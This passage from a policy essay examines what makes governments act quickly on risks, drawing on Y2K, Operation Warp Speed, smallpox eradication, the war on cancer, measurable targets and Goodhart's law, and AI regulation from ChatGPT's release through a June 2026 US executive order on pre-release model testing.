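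The survey was quick, and its scores are rough. AI Impacts' high estimates were on average 80 per cent above its low ones, and more than half the cases might have scored above Szilárd on a generous reading. It found cases by searching the internet and asking friends, which would miss forgotten successes. Its most useful result is that the cases averaged 3.8 on the feedback criterion, where a high score meant that people had little to go on, and none scored above 7. Even Switzerland, which built its mountain defences before it had been attacked, could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts says this could mean either that feedback is usually available, and so will be for AI, or that AI is unusual in offering very little.

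Y2K suggests that fast action without a disaster depends partly on whether people can test for the danger in advance. Engineers could set a clock forward and see a reactor shut down. The biologists of 1974 could not release a dangerous bacterium to see what it would do, but they could test whether laboratory strains survived outside the laboratory. Both groups could learn about the danger without waiting for an accident, and in both cases the evidence improved after people had begun to act.

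### What a shock supplies

A shock can bring harm, surprise, a deadline and a belief shared by everyone who has to act. In these cases, some of those appear separately.

| Case | Harm before people acted | Surprise | Date set from outside | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K repairs | Minor failures | No | Yes | 23 months from the President's Council to the date |
| Montreal Protocol | None proved | Yes | No | 28 months from the report of the hole |
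| NASA | None | Yes | No | 10 months from Sputnik to the law |
| Swine flu programme | One death | Yes | Yes, the autumn flu season | 10 weeks to the funding law, 8 months to the first injections |
| Recombinant DNA | None | No | No | 13 months from first discussion to the pause, 2 more years to official rules |
| Blinding lasers | None in war | No | No | 9 years from proposal to protocol |

Harm did little of the work. In five of the six cases nobody could point to a death, and the sixth began with one.

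Shared belief seems to have been necessary in every case, but it was not enough to make anyone act quickly. By 1995 governments broadly agreed that armies should not set out to blind soldiers, and it had taken them nine years to write that down. Shared belief, like "aligned politics" after disasters, is easy to infer from the action it is meant to explain. Y2K is a partial check, because the British survey measured awareness in 1995, before most of the work began. Belief mattered there once it spread from IT managers to people with the power to spend money.

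The quickest government decisions, on NASA and the flu vaccine, also involved a surprise. A surprise can create a shared belief in a day, whereas advocates of Y2K repairs needed years of articles, hearings and auditors' letters. A fixed deadline does little to persuade anyone, and most computer professionals were still ignoring Bemer's warning 22 years after he gave it. But once people are persuaded, a deadline removes the hope that waiting will leave the problem to somebody else.

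None of the six cases shows a government moving at crisis speed without a surprise or a date set from outside. The cases are therefore consistent with the strictest version of the crisis hypothesis if "crisis" includes harmless shocks such as Sputnik, but not if it means a disaster. Because the cases were hand-picked, like Collison's list, they cannot show how often surprises or dates lead to action.

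They do suggest that a deadline must be hard to move. IT Brew's *Why nothing happened during Y2K* (2025) contrasts Y2K with the switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, which the US standards agency urges organisations to finish by 2035. Officials chose that year and can change it, as the World Health Assembly did with the deadline for the pandemic annex.

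## How does a measurable goal speed up a large effort?

A deadline gives people a reason to start, but they also need to know what counts as finished. The American programme to develop a COVID-19 vaccine had both a deadline and a numerical target, and it produced a vaccine faster than anyone had before. Many people now want governments to copy it for other problems. Federal auditors examined its contracts and results, so we can ask what the goal contributed and what money or fear would have achieved without it.

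### Operation Warp Speed

President Donald Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it together, under Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, and the army general Gustave Perna. The goal was to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021, according to HHS's June 2020 fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*.

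Officials chose six vaccines to back from more than 100 candidates. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions from which the body's cells make a harmless viral protein. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine before. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca put instructions for the protein inside a modified virus, while Novavax and Sanofi made the protein itself.

Most accounts put Operation Warp Speed's budget at $18 billion, though two officials put it at $26 billion to $30 billion, according to *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, an economic analysis by D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues. Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later.

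### Checking the result instead of the steps

An official who can check the result of a project doesn't need to approve every step. Governments often can't check results as easily, so they control spending through procedure. Amanda Arnold, who studies science policy, points out in *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the main federal procurement rules fill 1,988 pages, while the guide to the flexible agreements that Warp Speed mostly used fills 53.

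Before taking the job, Slaoui asked the officials recruiting him, "Is this empowered 100%?", according to the Pulitzer Center. He and Perna did not need permission for most decisions. By contrast, a senior defence official told Arnold (2023) that making policy in the 2009 swine flu response had meant "making sure everybody agrees with something". The White House probably gave up so much control mainly because of the emergency. *Innovation Governance During Crisis* (Arnold, 2023), which draws on two years of interviews with officials, names presidential support and an existing policy model to follow as the two conditions for success in such programmes. But the goal made delegating less risky, because anyone could count the doses.

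A count of doses does not show whether the government overpaid for them. By March 2021 federal departments had committed $12.5 billion through the flexible agreements, and Arnold found the spending hard to trace when third parties managed the contracts. Officials also left out the body that Congress had set up to coordinate responses to biological threats.

### Several bets at once

Suppose that each candidate vaccine has a 40 per cent chance of success, and that the failure of one makes no difference to the chances of the others. All of three candidates then fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 78 per cent. For n candidates that each succeed with probability p,

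P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Real vaccine candidates can fail for the same reason. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance no vaccine can work against the virus, and that otherwise each candidate has an even chance. Each still has a 40 per cent chance overall, but backing more of them helps less than if they succeeded or failed independently.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one success if failures are independent | Chance if they share the 20 per cent risk |
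|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 6 | 95% | 79% |

D'Souza and colleagues give a more realistic estimate. The four most promising vaccine candidates available in 2020 each had an estimated 28.8 per cent chance of success. If their failures had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 74.3 per cent. But three of them relied on the same technology, which lowered it to 63.1 per cent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 65.8 per cent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6 per cent chance of success.

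Trying candidates one at a time is cheaper. In the independent example, a government that tried up to six and stopped at the first success would need 2.4 attempts on average. If each attempt takes a year and costs $3 billion, a sixth of Warp Speed's budget, this would cost about $7 billion, while trying all six at once would cost $18 billion. The extra $11 billion saves about 1.4 years. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day. If a vaccine arriving 1.4 years earlier had prevented 1 per cent of that loss over the period, it would have saved about $130 billion.

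The six teams' chances combine into a 95 per cent chance of success only if all six are pursuing the same goal. Warp Speed's goal specified doses and left the technology open, so any of the six vaccines could meet it. *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022) notes that the FDA announced that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective to win emergency authorisation. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* reports that the government's trial network also used matching protocols so that researchers could compare the vaccines.

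### When to stop, and what to pay for

With a pass mark fixed in advance, companies and officials know what will count as failure before they favour a candidate. In each large trial, an independent board counted infections at set points among people given the vaccine and people given a placebo. Weak candidates could also fail earlier. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists $38 million for a Merck vaccine, which the company abandoned in January 2021 after a poor immune response in the first human trial.

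GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) describes the exit clauses that the government wrote into its vaccine contracts. For example, officials could end Moderna's contract if its vaccine failed to win authorisation. They hardly needed these clauses, and in April 2021 all six companies still had contracts, although only three had an authorised vaccine. Officials used the trial results mainly to decide where to buy more, and in December 2020 they ordered another 100 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna.

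Companies normally wait for approval before building large production lines, because a failed vaccine would make the lines worthless. Warp Speed paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running. By November 2020, before the FDA had authorised any vaccine, the government had contracted for 600 million doses at an estimated $12.8 billion. D'Souza and colleagues cite a calculation that getting this capacity three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States. Spending that would normally look reckless was easier to defend when officials could say exactly what they were buying and how much each month of delay would cost.

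The goal also affected how the government could pay. "Push" funding covers a company's costs whether or not it succeeds, while "pull" funding pays only for success. Pull funding therefore needs a definition of success that both sides can check. Pfizer refused development money and agreed to receive $19.50 a dose once its vaccine was authorised. Moderna received payments as it reached milestones, plus a bonus of $3 a dose if it won authorisation by 31 January 2021, which it did six weeks early.

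Pull funding, which pays only for success, becomes expensive when some candidates are unlikely to succeed. In an example from D'Souza and colleagues, developing a vaccine costs $1 billion, and one company has a 50 per cent chance of success while another has 10 per cent. The first will try if success pays $2 billion, but the second needs $10 billion. A government that must offer both the same price expects to pay 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 10, or $6 billion. Covering both companies' costs would take only $2 billion. But a company with its costs covered has less reason to finish or to report its spending honestly, so Warp Speed combined pull funding with covering costs.

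### The target it missed

Warp Speed missed its goal of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Suitably equipped factories and trained staff were scarce, and supplies that had once arrived within a week took 4 to 12 weeks. The government had distributed 290.7 million doses by 25 April, according to Reuters' *U.S. administers 228.7 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), and passed 300 million later that week, as Roy reported.

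Officials had a second target of injecting 20 million doses by the end of 2020, but Americans had received just over 3 million, according to Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020). This was partly because state officials, who had to organise the injections, often did not know how many doses they would get or when.

Operation Warp Speed's goal had a number and a date, so auditors and reporters could measure the shortfall within weeks, which they could not have done with a goal of "vaccines as soon as possible". People revised the goal anyway. In the summer of 2020, Slaoui suggested a later date in a medical journal, in a passage that gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes. That December, HHS's *Fact Sheet* still gave 300 million doses as the goal, but attached the January date only to the "initial doses". In 2023, *How To Reuse the Operation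 Warp Speed Model*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, described the goal as one vaccine that companies could make at scale and distribute by the end of 2020.

| Goal | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million doses by January 2021 | HHS, June 2020 | Missed by three to four months |
| 300 million doses in the first half of 2021 | Slaoui and a colleague, summer 2020 | Met in late April |
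| 300 million doses, the first by January 2021 | HHS, December 2020 | First doses on time, no date for the rest |
| One vaccine ready to make and distribute by the end of 2020 | Institute for Progress, 2023 | Met |

Operation Warp Speed missed its target as originally worded but met later versions of it. It was still remarkably fast, but anyone citing it as evidence that ambitious targets work should mention that it missed the original target.

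### The Moon and smallpox

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shocked the United States by making Yuri Gagarin the first person in space, and Kennedy had then asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space project that the United States could win. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, advised that a Moon landing needed a far larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would give little advantage. Kennedy chose the goal partly because everyone would be able to see who reached it first.

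The goal did not specify how to reach the Moon. NASA compared three ways of getting there and in 1962 chose one in which a small craft would land while the main ship stayed in lunar orbit. Whole Moon programmes, unlike vaccine projects, were too expensive to run in parallel. D'Souza and colleagues put the programme's cost at $177 billion in 2023 dollars. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test, and NASA did not fly another crew for 21 months, but it still met the deadline, in July 1969. Eight years is slower than a crisis response, but when Kennedy announced the goal, the only American who had been in space had spent 15 minutes on the flight.

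Smallpox is a better test of whether a goal can work without a shock, because the disease had been killing people for centuries and no sudden event started the campaign. The Soviet Union proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, and the World Health Assembly adopted the goal the next year. Little happened for several years because countries gave hardly any money. In 1967 WHO began an intensified programme with its own budget and the aim of finishing in ten years. That year the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people.

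The smallpox programme also switched from counting vaccinations to counting cases. Health officials had at first tried to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population, but India reported hundreds of millions of vaccinations in the 1960s and still had epidemics. Under the new programme, teams searched for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, which took far less vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Independent commissions certified a region as free of the disease only after at least two years of active searching without a case, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

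The smallpox campaign shows that an agreed, measurable goal can sustain a worldwide effort without a shock, even between Cold War rivals. But it took 21 years from the decision to eradicate the disease to the declaration that it was gone, and the goal achieved little by itself for the first eight. WHO had an equally measurable goal for malaria but gave it up in 1969 as mosquitoes grew resistant to insecticide.

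### Proposals to copy Warp Speed

Politicians and campaigners have asked for a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease, climate technology and much else. D'Souza and colleagues argue that the model suits few problems. The harm must be very large, and it must be urgent, meaning that losses mount from week to week. Much of the benefit must also go to people other than the buyer (economists call these benefits spillovers), so ordinary sales would not pay for the work. For example, a vaccinated person protects strangers but will not pay extra for that. The problem must also require unusual coordination between agencies and have a well-defined technical solution.

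Alzheimer's disease is less suited to a crash programme because it does not spread from person to person, a company that found a cure would make a fortune, and scientists may still need to do much of the basic research. The science behind mRNA vaccines was far more advanced on the eve of the pandemic, at about 6 or 7 on the nine-point scale that the US Defense Department uses to rate how mature a technology is. Arnold calls this readiness "a lucky break". During the Second World War, an American commission developed a flu vaccine in under two years because scientists had been working on one since the 1930s, while crash programmes against anthrax and other poorly understood diseases failed.

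D'Souza and colleagues think that removing carbon dioxide from the air fits much better, since almost all the benefit goes to other people. They suggest a target of a billion tons a year by 2030 for less than $100 a ton, rising to 6 billion tons by 2050. The Institute for Progress also favours carbon capture, along with a universal coronavirus or flu vaccine and a more resilient electricity grid. Carbon removal passes the urgency test less easily, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide builds up over decades. The target is also hard to check because, while the gas a machine injects underground is fairly simple to weigh, it is much harder to measure how much extra carbon a field is storing and for how long.

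The model may also be hard to sustain. Slaoui left in February 2021, and D'Souza and colleagues found that the programme soon returned to ordinary bureaucratic methods and responded slowly to new variants of the virus. *Maintaining Warp Speed*, which proposes a permanent version, lists the original programme's focus on one disease as a weakness. The narrow goal let Slaoui ignore everything else in 2020, but it also gave officials little reason to prepare for what came next.

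### Beyond money and fear

Some of the speed did not come from the goal. Moderna and government scientists settled on their vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. HHS had promised nearly $1 billion to Johnson & Johnson and Moderna before anyone announced Warp Speed. Pfizer, which took no development money, won authorisation first. Britain, which ran its own vaccine programme, authorised Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States did. Vanity Fair (2023) is probably right that some companies would have succeeded without the government.

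The goal probably mattered more for quantity. D'Souza and colleagues point out that a company with a proven vaccine can make money by selling it slowly, because it may get a similar price this year or next. Paying for hundreds of millions of doses by a certain date removed that incentive. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* goes further and argues that money and technology mattered only once the government had reorganised incentives, risk and coordination. That claim is hard to establish from one programme in which all of these changed at once.

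Warp Speed's work on treatments and tests can be partly compared with its vaccine work, since the fear was the same. D'Souza and colleagues describe smaller budgets, less clearly defined sets of projects and looser management, with mixed results. The testing programme eventually helped bring more than 840 million tests to market. For treatments, officials had no equivalent of the 50 per cent mark, and the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation in June. The clearer goal for vaccines may not fully explain the difference, because vaccines also had a larger budget, and new variants made some of the antibody treatments less effective.

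The reverse case, a clear goal without enough money, is easier to find. COVAX, the international scheme to share vaccines with poorer countries, aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021. It too invested in factories before trial results were in. But it needed $6.4 billion for manufacturing and market preparation before the end of 2020 and did not get it, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. It did not ship its billionth dose until January 2022. The smallpox campaign was also short of money before 1967.

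A countable goal can also speed up the wrong project, as it did in the American swine flu programme of 1976.

Warp Speed could go ahead with almost no one taking a loss. The companies received money and guaranteed sales, and Congress had already approved most of the initial funds. In the attrition game, this means that V, the extra loss to whoever gives in first, was close to zero. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, disagree about who should give up what, and a target number of doses would not settle that.

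## What happens when a goal cannot be agreed or measured?

On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led as many as 150 marchers to the launch site in Florida. He told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that the government should be spending the money on feeding people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, Paine replied that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play" and that NASA would call off the launch if that would solve the problem.

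In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its poorest neighbourhoods. Part of his answer was that the people trying to fix them did not agree on what was wrong. Economists, policy specialists and engineers each described the problem in their own terms, doubted one another's descriptions, and mixed up questions of fact with questions of value. NASA's engineers also argued over three ways of reaching the Moon, but they all knew what would count as getting there.

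Money explains some of the difference. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, points out that drug companies spend little on some tropical diseases because they expect little profit from them. But other needs go unmet even though meeting them could be very profitable. When Nelson wrote, doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but had no comparable cure for breast or prostate cancer, and schools did not seem much better at teaching than they had been a century earlier.

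### Problems without a finish line

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber called most social problems "wicked", meaning hard to pin down rather than evil. They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as chess puzzles, which have a clear statement and a test that shows when someone has solved them. Poverty was one of their examples of a wicked problem. If people are poor because their region has too few jobs, the government should attract employers. If they are poor because they lack skills, it should train them. The way people define the problem therefore partly determines the solution they choose.

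A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. The effects of their work keep spreading for years, so nobody can run a final test of whether it succeeded. Planners can't rely on trial and error either, because a city that builds a motorway to see whether it helps cannot easily undo it.

A problem may be called "wicked" because people disagree about the goal, or because they agree on it but cannot tell when they have reached it. American legislators can count gun deaths but disagree about gun laws. In 1971 almost every American wanted a cure for cancer, but nobody could say what would count as one. Poor neighbourhoods present both difficulties. Any definition of their problem implies that somebody should pay, such as landlords, employers or taxpayers. In the attrition game this makes V large, so the groups will fight over the definition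 as hard as they would over who pays.

### When technology gets round the politics

Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, later published three rules in *Nature* in 2008 for when a new technology can solve a social problem despite such disputes. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them. The technology itself must largely cause the improvement. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. And researchers should be improving an existing standard technical core, because they are much less likely to succeed quickly if they still have to find one.

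Vaccines meet all three conditions. A vaccine acts mostly inside the body, so it protects people even where the health system is badly run. Because the benefit is clear, doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators can coordinate without agreeing on much else. Teaching children to read meets none of the conditions. No method has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective over a century.

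Nelson traces the difference to experiments, because rapid progress depends on being able to try a well-defined change and get clear feedback on it. A ship's captain could order sailors to drink lime juice, which was easy to do correctly, so it prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. A teaching method is much harder to copy. Researchers often cannot describe exactly what the successful teacher did, other pupils and life at home affect the result, and the lasting effects may take years to appear. Nelson concluded that spending heavily to improve practice in a poorly understood field is "a poor bet".

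Some proposals to copy famous projects also look doubtful under these rules. In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin call the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme misleading models for climate policy. The US government was the only customer for a bomb or a Moon rocket, whereas millions of companies and households have to adopt low-carbon technology and keep paying for it. Carbon removal, which D'Souza and colleagues favour, is closer to Apollo than most climate measures are, because governments could be the main buyers.

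The three rules are easier to apply to old technologies than to new ones, because once a technology has worked, it will seem to have contained the cause of the improvement. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using the rules to screen technologies within a longer process of choosing between them, a less demanding use than predicting success.

### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer and called for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon", as *National Cancer Act of 1971* records. When he signed the act that December, he said Congress had committed itself to provide "whatever is necessary, for the conquest of cancer", according to the National Cancer Institute. The philanthropist Mary Lasker had spent years turning cancer into a national cause, and few politicians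 opposed the bill.

Nobody had defined what conquering cancer would mean. Scientists now know that cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes, as The ASCO Post's *The National Cancer Act of 1971* explains, so no single trial could have shown that it had been conquered. Many leading scientists opposed the campaign because they feared it would take money from other research and spend it on practical work before anyone understood the disease. Benno Schmidt, the banker who chaired the Senate's advisory panel, privately agreed that basic research had to come first, although the campaign's public language suggested otherwise. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Craig Thompson, then head of the cancer centre, contrasts the campaign with Apollo, saying that NASA already had the physics it needed while cancer researchers still lacked much of the biology.

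*How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* reports that by 1977 Schmidt was asking Congress and the public for patience. The cancer death rate among American men rose from 249.3 per 100,000 in 1970 to 279.8 in 1990, then fell to 221.1 in 2006. Some reviewers concluded that the war on cancer had failed. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* attributes much of the rise to tobacco. Many of the people who died in the 1980s had begun smoking long before the war on cancer started, so the death rate was a poor measure of what researchers had achieved. Because nobody had agreed on a measure in advance, critics and defenders could each choose the one that suited them.

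### Computer security after Y2K

Y2K and computer security make a closer comparison than the Moon and cancer, because many of the same officials worked on both problems in the same departments. The Y2K repairs had gone well, and Nextgov's *Lessons learned*, published just after the new year in 2000, reported that many observers expected security to be the government's next big computer problem. Clay Hollister, the chief information officer at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, called it "a much harder problem to manage than Y2K". Nobody knew who would attack, how or when. Emory Miller, an official at the General Services Administration, wanted a security chief with a role like John Koskinen's, but the Clinton administration had no plan to appoint one.

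A department that had fixed its date fields by 1999 had finished its Y2K repairs, but one that closes every known security hole today may have a new one tomorrow, because attackers look for whatever is left. Engineers could test for Y2K failures by setting a clock forward, but no test can show that a system will resist an attack nobody has thought of yet. People working on AI safety face the same difficulty. A year with no known breaches may mean good defences, good luck or an intruder nobody has noticed. Managers can count trained staff or updated machines, but those figures measure effort more than safety.

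Early evidence supported Hollister's prediction. Stephen Horn, the congressman whose subcommittee had graded departments on Y2K, later graded their computer security, giving the government as a whole a D-minus in 2000 and an F in both 2001 and 2002. Departments had made almost all their critical systems ready for Y2K in a similar length of time. The grades do not isolate the reason for the difference, because the security effort also lacked Y2K's emergency funding and a coordinator like Koskinen.

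### When the number becomes the goal

When a problem has no good measure, officials can choose a bad one. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A number is useful because it normally rises and falls with something people care about. There are usually easier ways to raise the number than improving the thing itself, but people have little reason to look for them until a job or a reputation depends on the number.

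On 2 April 2020 the British government promised 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day by the end of the month. Ministers announced that they had met the target, with about 122,000 tests on 30 April. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, revealed that the government had changed how it counted tests to reach that number. It had included about 40,000 kits that it had sent out but nobody had yet returned. The Independent's *Coronavirus* also describes this practice. Without those kits the total was about 82,000.

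David Norgrove, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to the health secretary on 11 May, after the government had announced a new aim of 200,000 tests a day. Norgrove (2020) asked whether the target meant testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested. These numbers can differ widely, and a minister who has not said which one matters can pick the largest. For example, a laboratory might have room for 100 tests, send out 80 kits, and get back 50 samples from 40 people, some of whom took the test twice.

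The target also did some good. Britain was carrying out only about 10,000 tests a day at the start of April, so even the lower total was a large increase in four weeks. The trick with the kits came at the end, when posting a kit was much quicker than processing a sample. Operation Warp Speed was less open to such tricks, because the Food and Drug Administration, which did not run the programme, had to authorise a vaccine before companies could count it as a success.

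### Does the goal cause the speed?

Measurable goals may not make anyone faster. Some problems may be easier, and an easy problem allows both a clear goal and quick progress. Leaders also choose problems that allow both, as Kennedy did with the Moon. Warp Speed, too, began after most of the basic research was done.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Governments face 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and they set measurable goals for 80 of the easy problems but only 20 of the hard ones. With or without a goal, half of the easy problems and 5 per cent of the hard ones are solved quickly.

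| | Problems | Solved fast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with a goal | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Easy, without a goal | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Hard, with a goal | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Hard, without a goal | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| All with a goal | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| All without a goal | 100 | 14 | 14% |

Problems with a goal are almost three times as likely to get a fast solution, even though the goals have no effect. To find out whether goals matter, researchers need to compare similar problems with and without a goal. They also need cases where someone set a clear goal for a hard problem.

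After 2001, England published ratings of its hospitals and threatened the managers of those that missed targets for waiting times, a policy critics called "targets and terror". The longest permitted wait for a planned operation fell in steps from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. Scotland has a similar health service but did not adopt the policy. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The results differed between published and unpublished figures, but both showed a relative fall. Scotland later caught up by holding its hospitals more strictly to targets, according to LSE's *Improving public services*.

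Wales is the more telling case because it also had targets. But Welsh hospitals believed that missing them would bring extra money, and waiting times fell less there than in England. So targets worked better when missing them had bad consequences for the hospital. These comparisons are good evidence that goals can speed up work, since the patients and operations were much the same in all three countries. But surgeons already knew how to do the operations, and even in England the improvement took years.

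Clear goals have a much poorer record when the problem is hard. In May 1997 President Bill Clinton called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years and invoked Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing. The goal had a date and a result that anyone could check, and vaccines were a proven technology. In September 2007 Merck stopped a large trial because its vaccine was not preventing infection, and no other vaccine was ready. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's cells. Vaccine developers knew that the immune system could defeat the COVID-19 virus because most people recover from it, but they had no such assurance about HIV.

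In 2002 a US law with wide support in both parties required every pupil to be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. Each state chose its own tests and pass marks, and some lowered their pass marks. No state reached the goal, and Congress replaced the law in 2015.

In 1996 the American Cancer Society, a charity, gave the war on cancer the measurable goal it had lacked when it challenged the country to halve the 1990 death rate by 2015. The rate fell by 26 per cent, or about 1.2 per cent a year, according to The ASCO Post. Halving it would have taken a fall of 2.7 per cent a year. The rate improved most for cancers that doctors already had ways to prevent, detect or treat, including lung, colon, breast and prostate cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *American Cancer Society Report Assesses Progress Against Goals Set for Nation*.

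The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that by 2023 the cancer death rate was 34 per cent below its 1991 peak. This implies that the rate fell by about 1.4 per cent a year after the charity's 2015 deadline, no more slowly than before. The goal probably made little difference, but the charity had no power over hospitals, tobacco companies or federal budgets. A government with those powers might have done better.

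These cases suggest that a measurable goal speeds up work people already know how to do, but helps little when they don't know how. A vaccine programme and a waiting-list target are therefore poor evidence of what a deadline would achieve in a field without a tested method.

The difficulty of a problem can change, however. Nelson argues that scientists may have to transform the technology in a field before they can study it well. In the 1950s researchers learned to mass-produce a freeze-dried smallpox vaccine that survived tropical heat. The eradication campaign could hardly have reached remote villages without it. Similarly, over a longer period, the National Cancer Act paid for much of the cell and molecular biology that researchers later used to design treatments. By the Act's fiftieth anniversary, about a third of American cancer patients were receiving some form of immunotherapy, which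 uses the body's own defences to fight the disease.

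## What have AI events set in motion so far?

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or the 2008 financial crisis. But several AI events have surprised governments, and some led to official action within months. To compare them with the earlier cases, we need to know how much harm each had done when people responded, how long the response took, whether it was binding, and whether it set a goal with a deadline.

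### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers had been using similar software for years, but now millions of people saw for themselves what it could do. The release was more like Sputnik than Chernobyl because it showed the public what a technology could do without injuring anyone.

Italy was the first to make a binding response. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, its data protection authority used existing law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a recent leak of users' information and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then listed the changes it wanted and gave the company until 30 April to make most of them, and the service returned on 28 April. China's internet regulator, also relying on existing laws, published draft rules for services like ChatGPT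 in April, and the final rules took effect on 15 August.

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT appeared. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report to the government, including on their safety tests, and it gave federal agencies dozens of tasks with deadlines. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later.

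Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park two days after Biden's order. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no obligations, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models.

The European Union took longer but went furthest. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no specific rules for models that can be used for almost anything. Member states had begun drafting a passage on these general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the European Parliament demanded much stricter duties for the models behind chatbots, and negotiators agreed on a version of them that December. Since August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's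 release, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

It is hard to say how much of this ChatGPT caused. ChatGPT is probably why European negotiators spent the last months of 2023 arguing about general-purpose models. But they could add rules within a year only because they already had a bill, much as the experts after Chernobyl already had the IAEA's guidelines. The US had no such bill, so Biden relied on an executive order, which the next president could revoke without Congress.

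Not every warning from that period led to action. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known researchers, signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused.

### Washington acts before the summer

Two American actions in June 2026 came before the incident that later drew most attention, so that incident cannot have caused them.

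On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration between officials who feared that advanced models would greatly speed up cyberattacks and those who wanted to avoid regulation. Under the order, companies may give officials up to 30 days' early access to a model. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the order told agencies to design this voluntary framework by 1 August, so the government itself had a dated goal. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing the most advanced models before release, and noted that the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order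 drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, also treated it as a sharp change of direction.

The order almost failed. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", raised concerns (BGR Group, 2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, calls the June text a scaled-back version of that draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. One adviser's concerns seem to have delayed even a voluntary measure by 12 days.

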